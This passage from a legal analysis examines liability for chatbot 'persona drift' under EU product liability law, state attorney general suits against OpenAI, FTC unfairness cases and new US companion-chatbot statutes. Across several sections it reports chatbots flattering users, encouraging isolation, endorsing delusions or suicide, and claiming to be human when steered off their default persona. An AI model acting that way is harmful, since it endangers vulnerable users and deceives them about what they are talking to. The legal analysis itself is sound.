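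The rule on technical complexity could matter most for persona drift. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove causation. Under the rule, a family could use transcripts to show that drift was a likely cause, without access to the model's activations. The rule would be less help in proving that a different reply would have prevented a suicide, because that is not only a technical question.

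### The development-risk defence

The European state of the art defence excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The recitals specify the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. The Court of Justice had interpreted the 1985 directive in much the same way in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), holding that the test is the state of accessible knowledge, not industry practice. The court's adviser gave the example of a study published only in Chinese in a regional journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably have found. A paper in English that anyone can download is plainly accessible.

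Under the 1985 directive, the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if no one could have fixed it. An English court applied this rule in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew of the risk but could not screen the blood for it. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known.

This reasoning leaves chatbot developers little room to use the defence. Bing's behaviour and the work of Li and colleagues had made drift discoverable by early 2024, long before anyone published a cap. A developer whose chatbot reaches the European market after 8 December 2026 could hardly claim that nobody knew drift was possible. It might still succeed with a narrower argument, such as that a new kind of model failed in a way no existing test could reveal.

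Updates weaken the defence further. The directive refers both to knowledge when the product reached the market and to knowledge while the manufacturer controlled it. The recital mentions only the period of control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs its own chatbot would therefore have trouble arguing that only knowledge available at launch counts.

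Another defence excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It doesn't apply to defects caused by software, updates or the lack of an update needed for safety, if these were under the manufacturer's control. The directive creates no general duty to issue updates, so developers don't have to add a cap merely because one exists. But if a chatbot becomes unsafe because it lacks an available update, the developer can't escape liability by showing that it was safe when it was released.

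### National laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's government introduced its bill in February, and the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive reform of product liability law since 1989. Parliament has since passed it, on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's draft had not reached parliament as a government bill by 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027,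 according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). That would be more than three weeks after the deadline. Where a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

Member states may also remove the development-risk defence. Finland's draft omits it, so a developer there could be liable even for a defect nobody could have discovered. The law firm Covington (2025), in an article updated in August 2026, lists nine countries keeping the defence, including Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. The rules on evidence differ too. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents, while Finland's limits orders to existing evidence. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden describe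 the "excessive difficulties" test in less demanding terms, which may conflict with the directive.

National law still governs claims based on a developer's fault. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. It defended that decision in October after some lawmakers had called for the proposal's revival (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

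### Does publishing safety research increase legal risk?

Published research can defeat the European defence even if no competitor has acted on it, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on industry practice. In Nebraska, the research would count only if it made the technology reasonably available. In California, it would be one more piece of evidence about feasibility. In all three places, a claimant who defeats the defence still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the product was defective.

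A legal department that opposes monitoring because it creates evidence of what the company knew might oppose publication for the same reason. But keeping the results private gives limited protection. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton warn in *USA Trends and Developments* (2026) that defendants can face extensive discovery into internal testing and risk assessments even in cases they eventually win. In Europe, if a defendant withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product is defective.

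Avoiding the research altogether would protect a developer more in an American negligence case, where the plaintiff has to show that the developer knew or should have known of the risk. It would help much less in Europe, because other people's accessible research also counts against the developer.

The greater danger for research is that researchers will avoid studying commercial products. A study of open models creates little evidence against the company that funds it, but a study of the company's own chatbot could be used in every lawsuit about that chatbot, even though courts most need studies of this kind. Lu and colleagues had a good technical reason to use open models, but the next team will also have a legal reason to do so.

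Legislatures could reduce this problem by extending the logic of Rule 407 to published safety tests, so that plaintiffs could use them to prove feasibility but not fault. But plaintiffs would lose some of their best evidence, and a company could publish a damaging result just to keep it from a jury. A better rule would protect only companies that publish promptly and also act on what they find, because a developer that does neither leaves its users and other developers exposed to a risk it understands.

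## The state attorneys general suits against OpenAI: consumer protection law

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue OpenAI without an injured client, whereas a user who sues has to prove that ChatGPT's design caused their own injury. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and most of these laws also cover unfair ones. Attorneys general can enforce them on the public's behalf, and by the end of October 2026 at least ten states had sued OpenAI under such laws. The privacy group EPIC writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption," though legislators wrote most of these consumer protection laws long before chatbots existed.

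### Who sued, and for what

Florida filed the first suit on 1 June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states have the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe without good grounds. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and has given dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI made it sycophantic and had it imitate emotion to make users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Most of the claims rest on consumer protection statutes, though Montana also sues under its privacy law and Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

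According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states are following New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. A judge later added $567 million. The eight states want OpenAI to pay penalties and change how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

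OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry.

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists two counts, one under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under a law on children's online safety. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas also wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models.

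More suits may follow. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* describes a joint investigation in which, in June, the states demanded records on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged. Those records could include internal tests of long conversations, which private plaintiffs would want.

As of December 2026, the only ruling found in the state cases decided which court should hear Florida's suit. Breckenridge (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* that the defendants had moved the suit to federal court and the state had asked for it to be sent back. A federal judge returned it to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. While preparing to hire outside lawyers, the Iowa Attorney General's Office described the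 claims as novel and said no court had yet decided any like them.

### Florida's complaint

The Florida Attorney General's Office's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot in which, according to News From The States, OpenAI describes its parental controls as "Built with safety in mind". The words "Not so." make up the entire first numbered paragraph.

Four of the ten counts against OpenAI fall under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is therefore asking a court to rule on the standard of care OpenAI owed as well as on its advertising.

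Much of Florida's complaint is about ChatGPT's character. The state alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT reluctant to say no, and cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That ratio proves little by itself, since an assistant should say yes to most requests. Florida also objects to ChatGPT using "I" and calling itself a friend, which the state treats as a false claim to human characteristics.

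The allegations about testing are more damaging. Florida says OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation instead of several months to launch it a day before Google's new model, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

The design-defect count is weak by comparison. Florida's alternatives are a chatbot "without the harm-causing features" and a company that listens to its own safety researchers. The state doesn't name activation capping, character training or any other persona method, and an expert would struggle to build and test either alternative as described. The judge who dismissed the saw-brake claim in *Dixon* would have wanted far more. The consumer protection counts don't require an alternative design, so this weakness doesn't necessarily defeat the case.

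Florida is seeking damages, an order against further misrepresentation, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. "Wilful" includes conduct that the company should have known was unfair or deceptive. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. The New Mexico verdict is a better guide to what a jury might award, but the theoretical maximum gives OpenAI a strong reason to settle.

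In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. Florida also objects to ChatGPT's first-person language and wants to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Of the states' reported requests, Florida's comes closest to asking a court to control a chatbot's persona.

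Persona stabilization would not give Florida what it wants, because it would hold ChatGPT to the Assistant persona, which also uses "I" and which Florida already considers deceptive. It might help with the more serious part of Florida's objection, since Qwen invented a human biography for itself when Lu and colleagues pushed it away from the Assistant persona.

OpenAI's public response to Florida concerned two shootings mentioned in the complaint. According to WIXY's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, the company said its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support.

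Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, predicted that other plaintiffs would use Florida's suit as a model. Texas has already copied some of it, including the claim that OpenAI owes its rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users".

### Deception: advertising that the research contradicts

Under Florida law, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a similar federal law, also asks whether the claim would matter to a consumer's decision. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

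Suppose a developer advertises "the same safe assistant, however long you talk", but its own tests show that the model often starts to endorse delusions after 200 messages. Reasonable customers would believe this false claim, and it would matter to anyone choosing a chatbot for a teenager. An attorney general could win this case without proving that capping works or that the chatbot caused a particular death.

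Real safety claims are usually vaguer. OpenAI can argue that "Built with safety in mind" describes an intention. Florida also quotes the claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which investigators can test more easily by opening teenage accounts. In August 2025, OpenAI stated that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. Florida can use that statement to show what OpenAI knew, while OpenAI can argue that it disclosed the problem. That defence is weak if parents saw the advertisement but not the statement.

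A developer's published description of its model's character could also count as a claim. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) describes Texas's position that it may pursue any public statement that departs from a company's practice, even if no consumer relied on it. On that reading, OpenAI would risk a violation whenever ChatGPT departed from the Model Spec. That reading goes too far, because the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and every model will sometimes fall short. If states treated each failure as a lie, developers would publish vaguer documents, and outsiders would find it harder to tell when a model had departed from its intended character. A developer could lower its risk by publishing test results alongside the description.

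The main limit of a deception claim is the remedy. If ordered to stop calling ChatGPT safe, OpenAI could comply by changing its advertising without changing the model. It could also add a notice that the assistant's behaviour may change in long conversations, which would do little for a user who is already delusional. Deception law discourages developers from promising a stable persona that they haven't tested, but it doesn't require them to provide one.

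### Unfairness: a missing safeguard and no promise

A developer can act unfairly even if it promises nothing. Since 1994, federal law has defined a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. State definitions differ, and Florida's complaint quotes both the federal test and an older, looser one that covers practices that offend public policy and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers".

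Suppose a second developer knows that its model drifts and knows of a method that would reduce the drift, but doesn't use it and never mentions safety. The first part of the federal unfairness test is whether this conduct is likely to cause substantial injury. Suicide and psychosis clearly qualify. Distress alone usually doesn't, because under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The state would have the same difficulty as a private plaintiff in a negligence case.

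The state should usually win on avoidability, most easily when the users are children. The developer would argue that users can close the app, which is a fair point about an ordinary annoying product, but a user who is becoming delusional may not recognise the danger.

The last part weighs the injuries against the method's cost and any loss of warmth or role-play, much as Hand's formula does. The state has one advantage over an injured user because it can base its claim on a likely injury. It can rely on evidence about users as a group and doesn't have to show that a capped reply would have saved Adam Raine. But it would still have no measurement of how well capping works in conversations with distressed users.

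An attorney general would therefore do better to challenge a lack of testing than the lack of a cap. Testing a model on long conversations before release is comparatively cheap, doesn't make the model less warm toward users and requires no new research. Florida already lists inadequate safety testing among the OpenAI practices it calls unfair, and it could develop that claim without bringing in a persona method.

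### How data security became an enforceable duty

The FTC has already used unfairness law to turn general expectations about technology into enforceable duties. Starting in the early 2000s, it brought cases against companies that stored customers' data carelessly, although no general federal statute specified which protections businesses had to use. Nearly all the companies settled. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that lawyers had come to treat these settlements almost like case law.

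Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to put firewalls at important points in its network. Wyndham contested the case, arguing that the FTC had never told businesses what security the law required.

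In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the case continue. It held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not to a list of required measures. The court reasoned that the statute requires weighing costs and benefits, and that a company hacked three times with so few basic protections could have seen that it might fail that test. It also pointed to an FTC guidebook for businesses and to the complaints in earlier cases. The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security had been unreasonable. The company settled that December and accepted 20 years of obligations, including annual audits of its card security.

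An attorney general could make the same argument about persona drift. Leaving out a safeguard can be unfair even if no rule names it, and developers have been warned. When a coalition of states wrote to AI companies about harm to vulnerable users, Iowa's attorney general said the states were "putting the A.I. giants on notice" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*).

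The analogy works better for some methods than for others. The FTC accused Wyndham of leaving out protections that were already routine. Character training and testing in long conversations are becoming routine, but activation capping is not close. A court that followed *Wyndham* could easily fault a developer that did nothing about drift but excuse one that trained and tested its model and chose not to use activation capping.

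*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) shows how such a duty can fail at the final stage. An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC found the laboratory's security unfair and ordered it to create a "reasonably designed" security programme.

The federal appeals court in Atlanta threw the order out. It assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, but held that the order was too vague to enforce because it imposed "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The court reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would call an expert to say what reasonable security included, and the judge would have to supply the order's missing requirements while deciding whether to punish the company for violating them.

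An order to "take reasonable measures to keep ChatGPT in its intended persona" would have the same fault. The Atlanta court's decisions bind federal courts in Florida, but not the state court hearing Florida's case. Still, any judge would hesitate to punish a company under an order that vague. An order to use the published capping settings would be clear, but settings chosen for other models might do nothing useful in ChatGPT.

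*LabMD* also makes unfairness law depend partly on negligence law. The court reasoned that an unfair practice must offend a policy found in the Constitution, statutes or the common law, and it treated negligence law as the source in LabMD's case. If other courts agree, an attorney general who claims that a developer acted unfairly by not using a persona method may first have to show that a reasonable developer would have used it.

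After *LabMD*, the FTC began to write more specific data-security orders. The orders listed measures such as staff training, access controls and encryption, and required an independent assessor and a yearly certification from a senior executive.

### The FTC's chatbot inquiry

The FTC has the power to treat chatbot safety as it treated data security, but so far it has only gathered information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The agency could learn from the answers which persona methods developers already use, which private plaintiffs can't easily find out.

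The FTC opened the inquiry as a study, not an enforcement case. As of December 2026, no resulting report, complaint or order had been found. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described federal enforcement as looming, but observed that attorneys general had made clear they would act without waiting for it, and they have since done so.

### Persona controls in a settlement

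In the near future, a persona control is most likely to become legally binding through a settlement. The attorneys general can cite Meta's August settlement, under which it could pay up to $18 billion, and OpenAI has already said that it wants to work with states. If a judge ordered ChatGPT to stop saying "I", OpenAI would probably challenge the order under the First Amendment. A settlement would avoid that challenge, because a company can agree to limits that a court might have no power to impose.

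The states' current demands are a poor starting point for such a term. Nobody has shown that a chatbot without first-person pronouns is less likely to encourage a suicidal user. A better term would specify the tests and acceptable results but let OpenAI choose the method. For example, OpenAI could agree to run each new model through 1,000 simulated conversations with distressed users, each 200 messages long, and to delay the release if more than an agreed share contained a reply that discouraged the user from seeking help. OpenAI could use a cap, better training or both to meet that limit.

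This would be specific enough to survive the objection in *LabMD*. The parties would have to agree on how to score the replies, and the states would need a way to check the results, for which they could borrow the independent assessor and the executive's certification from the FTC's newer orders. The states should also require OpenAI to report when it weakens or removes a safeguard, because a model that passed its tests in March may behave differently after an update in June.

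Such a settlement would bind only OpenAI and have limited value as a precedent. Users generally couldn't enforce it, because that right belongs to the states that signed. The *Wyndham* court agreed that earlier settlements did little to show Wyndham what the law required, because the companies had admitted no liability and had only promised to do certain things in future. It found the complaints in those cases more informative. An attorney general who wants to influence the rest of the industry should therefore describe the missing safeguard in the complaint as well as the settlement.

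A settlement could still affect other developers indirectly. If OpenAI met the agreed limit for a year in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, a rival would struggle to argue that it couldn't do the same. Rules of evidence restrict the use of settlements to prove fault, but a plaintiff's expert could rely on OpenAI's published test results without mentioning the settlement.

Once OpenAI had paid for the tests, it would also have a commercial reason to ask legislators to require them of its rivals. In its statement on the Texas suit, the company asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

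## Companion chatbot statutes: what they require and what they leave open

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that enacted such rules in 2026. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) found the laws more alike than different. None of the statutes described here mentions activation capping or character training. Several require "reasonable measures" to prevent certain chatbot behaviors, and a court would have to decide whether those measures include such techniques.

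### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as any system that converses in a human-like, adaptive way and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, research or technical help. It also excludes video-game characters that can't discuss mental health, sex or anything outside the game, and voice-controlled speakers that don't form relationships with users or stir their emotions.

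OpenAI would struggle to use the productivity exclusion for ChatGPT because of the word "only": ChatGPT helps with homework, but it also talks to people about loneliness. An assistant that drifts into acting as a companion can fall under the law even if nobody designed it as one.

The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available in California. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is not. The operator must also tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It may offer the chatbot only if it maintains and publishes a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

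When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on the number of crisis referrals and their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. They must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the statute doesn't define. Those methods measure the user's state, not the chatbot's behaviour, so an operator could comply without testing its model in a long conversation. The referral count is also hard to interpret. If an operator relies on the model to notice danger, a model that drifts and misses the signs will produce fewer referrals,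 which may look like an improvement.

Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a missed notice on each of 40 evenings might be one violation or 40.

### New York, Washington and Oregon

New York's law, *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025), covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. Baker McKenzie considers this definition narrower than California's, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that ChatGPT falls outside it. An assistant that drifts out of character would not obviously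 become covered, because drift is a departure from its design. Oregon's law uses nearly the same three features, while Washington's definition resembles California's.

| | California SB 243 | New York (first law) | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice for all users | If a reasonable person would be misled | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | At the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would think it human |
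| Crisis protocol | Prevent self-harm content; refer users | Reasonable efforts to detect and address; refer users | Detect, refer, and prevent content that encourages or describes self-harm | Evidence-based detection, referral, then further intervention |
| Extra rules for minors | Break reminders; limits on sexual content | None | Hourly notices; limits on sexual content and manipulative engagement | Break reminders; limits on sexual content, simulated romance, dependence and guilt |
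| Reporting | Annual report to the state from July 2027 | None | Protocol and referral count made public | Annual public report |
| Enforcement | Injured users; $1,000 minimum per violation | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Consumer Protection Act | Injured users; $1,000 minimum per violation |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | November 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's law has two main requirements, a crisis protocol (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*) and notices (New York State Senate's *Section 1702*, 2025). Users can't sue under this law, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains, and penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. In Oregon, by contrast, private suits are the only means of enforcement, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*.

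The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) restricts what a chatbot may tell an adult about itself more than the other three do. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks. Persona stabilization fits this duty well, since Qwen claimed a human past when steered away from the Assistant persona.

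Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide what a chatbot does when a user remains in danger after a referral. The statute does not define this further intervention, but repeated advice to seek help, which OpenAI cites in its defence in the *Raine* case, would probably not be enough.

One of Oregon's rules for minors is awkwardly drafted. It requires the operator to try to prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human, and it lists simulated emotional dependence and romantic interest as examples. An operator could argue that no reasonable person would believe they were talking to a human with an AI notice on the screen. A court should reject that argument because Oregon also requires the notice, so accepting it would leave the list with very little effect.

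### Laws on manipulative and simulated relationships

Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from using eight named manipulative techniques on minors. These include imitating a romantic partnership, praising the user excessively to create attachment, and encouraging isolation from family or friends. The duty applies when the operator knows that a user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that Oregon's trigger is broader, because the operator need only have reason to believe that a user is a minor.

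California then went further with SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law lists 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). They include claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering out of proportion to the context.

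Several of these behaviours appeared when the models in the Assistant Axis study drifted from their default persona. Others, such as flattery, may be part of that persona, in which case a cap along the axis would not help.

Adam's Law comes closest to describing persona stabilization in its memory rules. By default, a chatbot may not carry earlier conversations into later ones with a child, and only a parent can change that setting. For users aged 16 or 17, the operator may turn memory on by default only with "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its safety measures. The law's two examples are controls that stop memory from reinforcing risky topics and "research-backed technical controls, including limits on multiturn conversations". An operator could propose activation capping as such a control, but it would have to show that the cap was effective with teenagers, and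 nobody has published such a test. The operator could also leave memory off, in which case it would not need these guardrails.

An operator that allows children to use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and take measures that reasonably mitigate those risks. The assessment must cite the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. Research on drift could therefore end up in an operator's files, where a plaintiff might find it. Independent auditors must check compliance, and an injured child can sue.

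These duties begin on 1 July 2027. By default, a child's session ends after one hour, and daily use stops at two hours. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone, so some adults may also get a more restrained persona.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's separate rules for known minors. If the deletion takes effect on California's usual date for new laws, 1 January 2027, those rules will end six months before their replacements begin.

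New York passed a second law on 28 October. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek damages, the destruction of data or the shutdown of a chatbot. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the banned features include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, and that providers must verify users' ages.

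### Where persona stabilization fits

A statute can require a method (such as a particular notice), a process (such as maintaining a protocol), or a result (such as a chatbot that never claims to be human). Most of the duties to achieve a result require only reasonable measures towards it, so one bad reply doesn't prove a violation.

| Duty | What it prescribes | Effect of persona stabilization |
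|---|---|---|
| AI notices, break reminders and suitability warnings | Method | Irrelevant: the app can display them whatever the model writes |
| Crisis protocol | Process, with a required referral | Helps prevent harmful replies; does not replace detection |
| Evidence-based detection or measurement of suicidal thoughts | Process | Irrelevant: it concerns the user |
| Annual reports and published protocols | Process | Irrelevant, unless the operator includes the method in its protocol |
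| No claims to be human | Result, through reasonable measures | Helps, and might satisfy the duty if tests show it works |
| No romance, dependence, isolation or excessive flattery with minors | Result, through reasonable measures | Helps if the intended persona avoids these behaviours |
| No sexual content for minors | Result, through reasonable measures | Helps, but filters address it more directly |
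| Time limits for children (Adam's Law) | Method | Irrelevant |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Adam's Law) | Process | Helps as a mitigation, not as an assessment |
| Guardrails for memory (Adam's Law) | Result, with examples of methods | Might satisfy the duty, with evidence from long conversations |

The duties that operators can meet most easily don't depend on a model's character. Those that do mostly protect minors, and the statutes let operators choose how to meet them. If an operator rents its model, a court would have to judge the operator's measures by what the operator could control.

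### Negligence per se

Under negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself establish a breach of the standard of care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy after dark without lights died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that driving without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself, not just evidence of negligence. The lack of lights still had to contribute to the accident.

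The statute must also have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner failed to provide the pens that the law required for sheep, and a storm washed the animals overboard. The sheep's owner sued and lost because Parliament had required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on deck. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot could face the same objection. If an operator omitted an AI notice but the user always knew that the chatbot was software, the omission broke the law without causing the harm that the notice was meant to prevent.

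States apply the doctrine differently. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. Washington treats most statutory violations only as evidence of negligence.

In any state, negligence per se adds little when a statute requires only "reasonable measures", because proving a violation is then almost the same as proving ordinary negligence. The doctrine is therefore most useful when an operator fails to give a required notice, a duty to which persona stabilization is irrelevant. It is least useful for the duties that persona stabilization might help satisfy.

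The lists of banned behaviour still help plaintiffs. If a chatbot discouraged a child from confiding in adults, its operator can hardly claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable, because the legislature had already described that danger. An expert can then testify about which measures would have prevented the harm.

### Why compliance is usually not a defence

Courts generally treat a safety statute as a minimum. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the US Supreme Court held that a railway could be negligent at a dangerous crossing even if it had given every signal the law required. The Court reasoned that legislators can't foresee what care each crossing will require. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, too, compliance with a statute is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prevent a finding of negligence.

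SB 243 expressly adds its duties to those under other laws and relieves operators of none of them. Oregon's act similarly preserves other duties. Washington's has neither such a clause nor a safe harbour for operators that comply. Legislatures can instead make compliance count in a defendant's favour, as Utah did when it presumed that products meeting government standards were not defective.

Complying with a statute helps an operator most when the statute addresses the danger that injured the plaintiff. An operator that followed detailed rules on crisis referrals has a good answer to a family's claim that a referral should have used different words. Its compliance is a much weaker answer to a complaint about flattery, which those rules never addressed.

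### An example: 80 correct notices

Suppose a 34-year-old woman in Seattle uses a companion app from 8 pm to 1 am on 40 consecutive nights in early 2027. Each night, the app tells her at 8 pm and 11 pm that she is talking to an AI. She sees 80 accurate notices and never thinks the chatbot is human.

In the first week, the companion chatbot encourages the user to call her sister. By the fourth, it tells her that her sister has never understood her and that she needs nobody else. She stops answering calls and stays at home. Because she never mentions suicide or self-harm, the crisis protocol never starts. She then harms herself and survives with lasting injuries.

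The operator appears to have complied with Washington's statute, whose rule against encouraging isolation protects only minors. The California, New York and Oregon laws in the comparison table would not help an adult in her position either. Without a violation, she can't rely on negligence per se or claim statutory damages.

She can still bring claims for negligence and defective design. The operator's best argument is that the legislature considered isolation and decided to protect only children from it. She can reply that the legislature set a minimum for adults and that the notices dealt with a danger she never faced. The case would depend on what the operator knew about long conversations, whether it tested them, and whether a persona method or a simpler precaution would have changed the replies. I think a jury should be free to find the operator negligent on these facts, especially if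 the operator's tests had revealed the drift.

Now suppose she is 15 and the operator knows it. Washington's list includes encouraging isolation, so the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it. Notices alone almost certainly wouldn't qualify. An operator that had trained the character to direct lonely users towards other people, tested it over weeks of simulated conversation and corrected the failures would have a strong defence, even without activation capping.

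Her remedy would be more limited than the statute's language suggests. Washington makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act, but private plaintiffs under that act must show an injury to business or property, and the state's courts don't count personal injury. LexBlog adds that the chatbot law provides no statutory damages. Her family would therefore probably rely on negligence and offer the violation as evidence. After July 2027, a child in her position in California could sue under Adam's Law itself. That law lists encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, though it doesn't name isolation.

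### Proposals for a broader duty

California nearly adopted a general duty of this kind. According to summaries reproduced in CalMatters (2026), earlier versions of SB 1119 would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor, and would have provided for punitive damages. Neither provision appears in the summary of the enacted law.

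Newsom had already vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He objected that restrictions this broad might amount to a ban on minors using the technology. That is a serious objection to a duty that demands a perfect result, but a much weaker one to a duty to avoid unreasonable risks, because a developer can make harmful replies rare without being able to show that its model is incapable of them.

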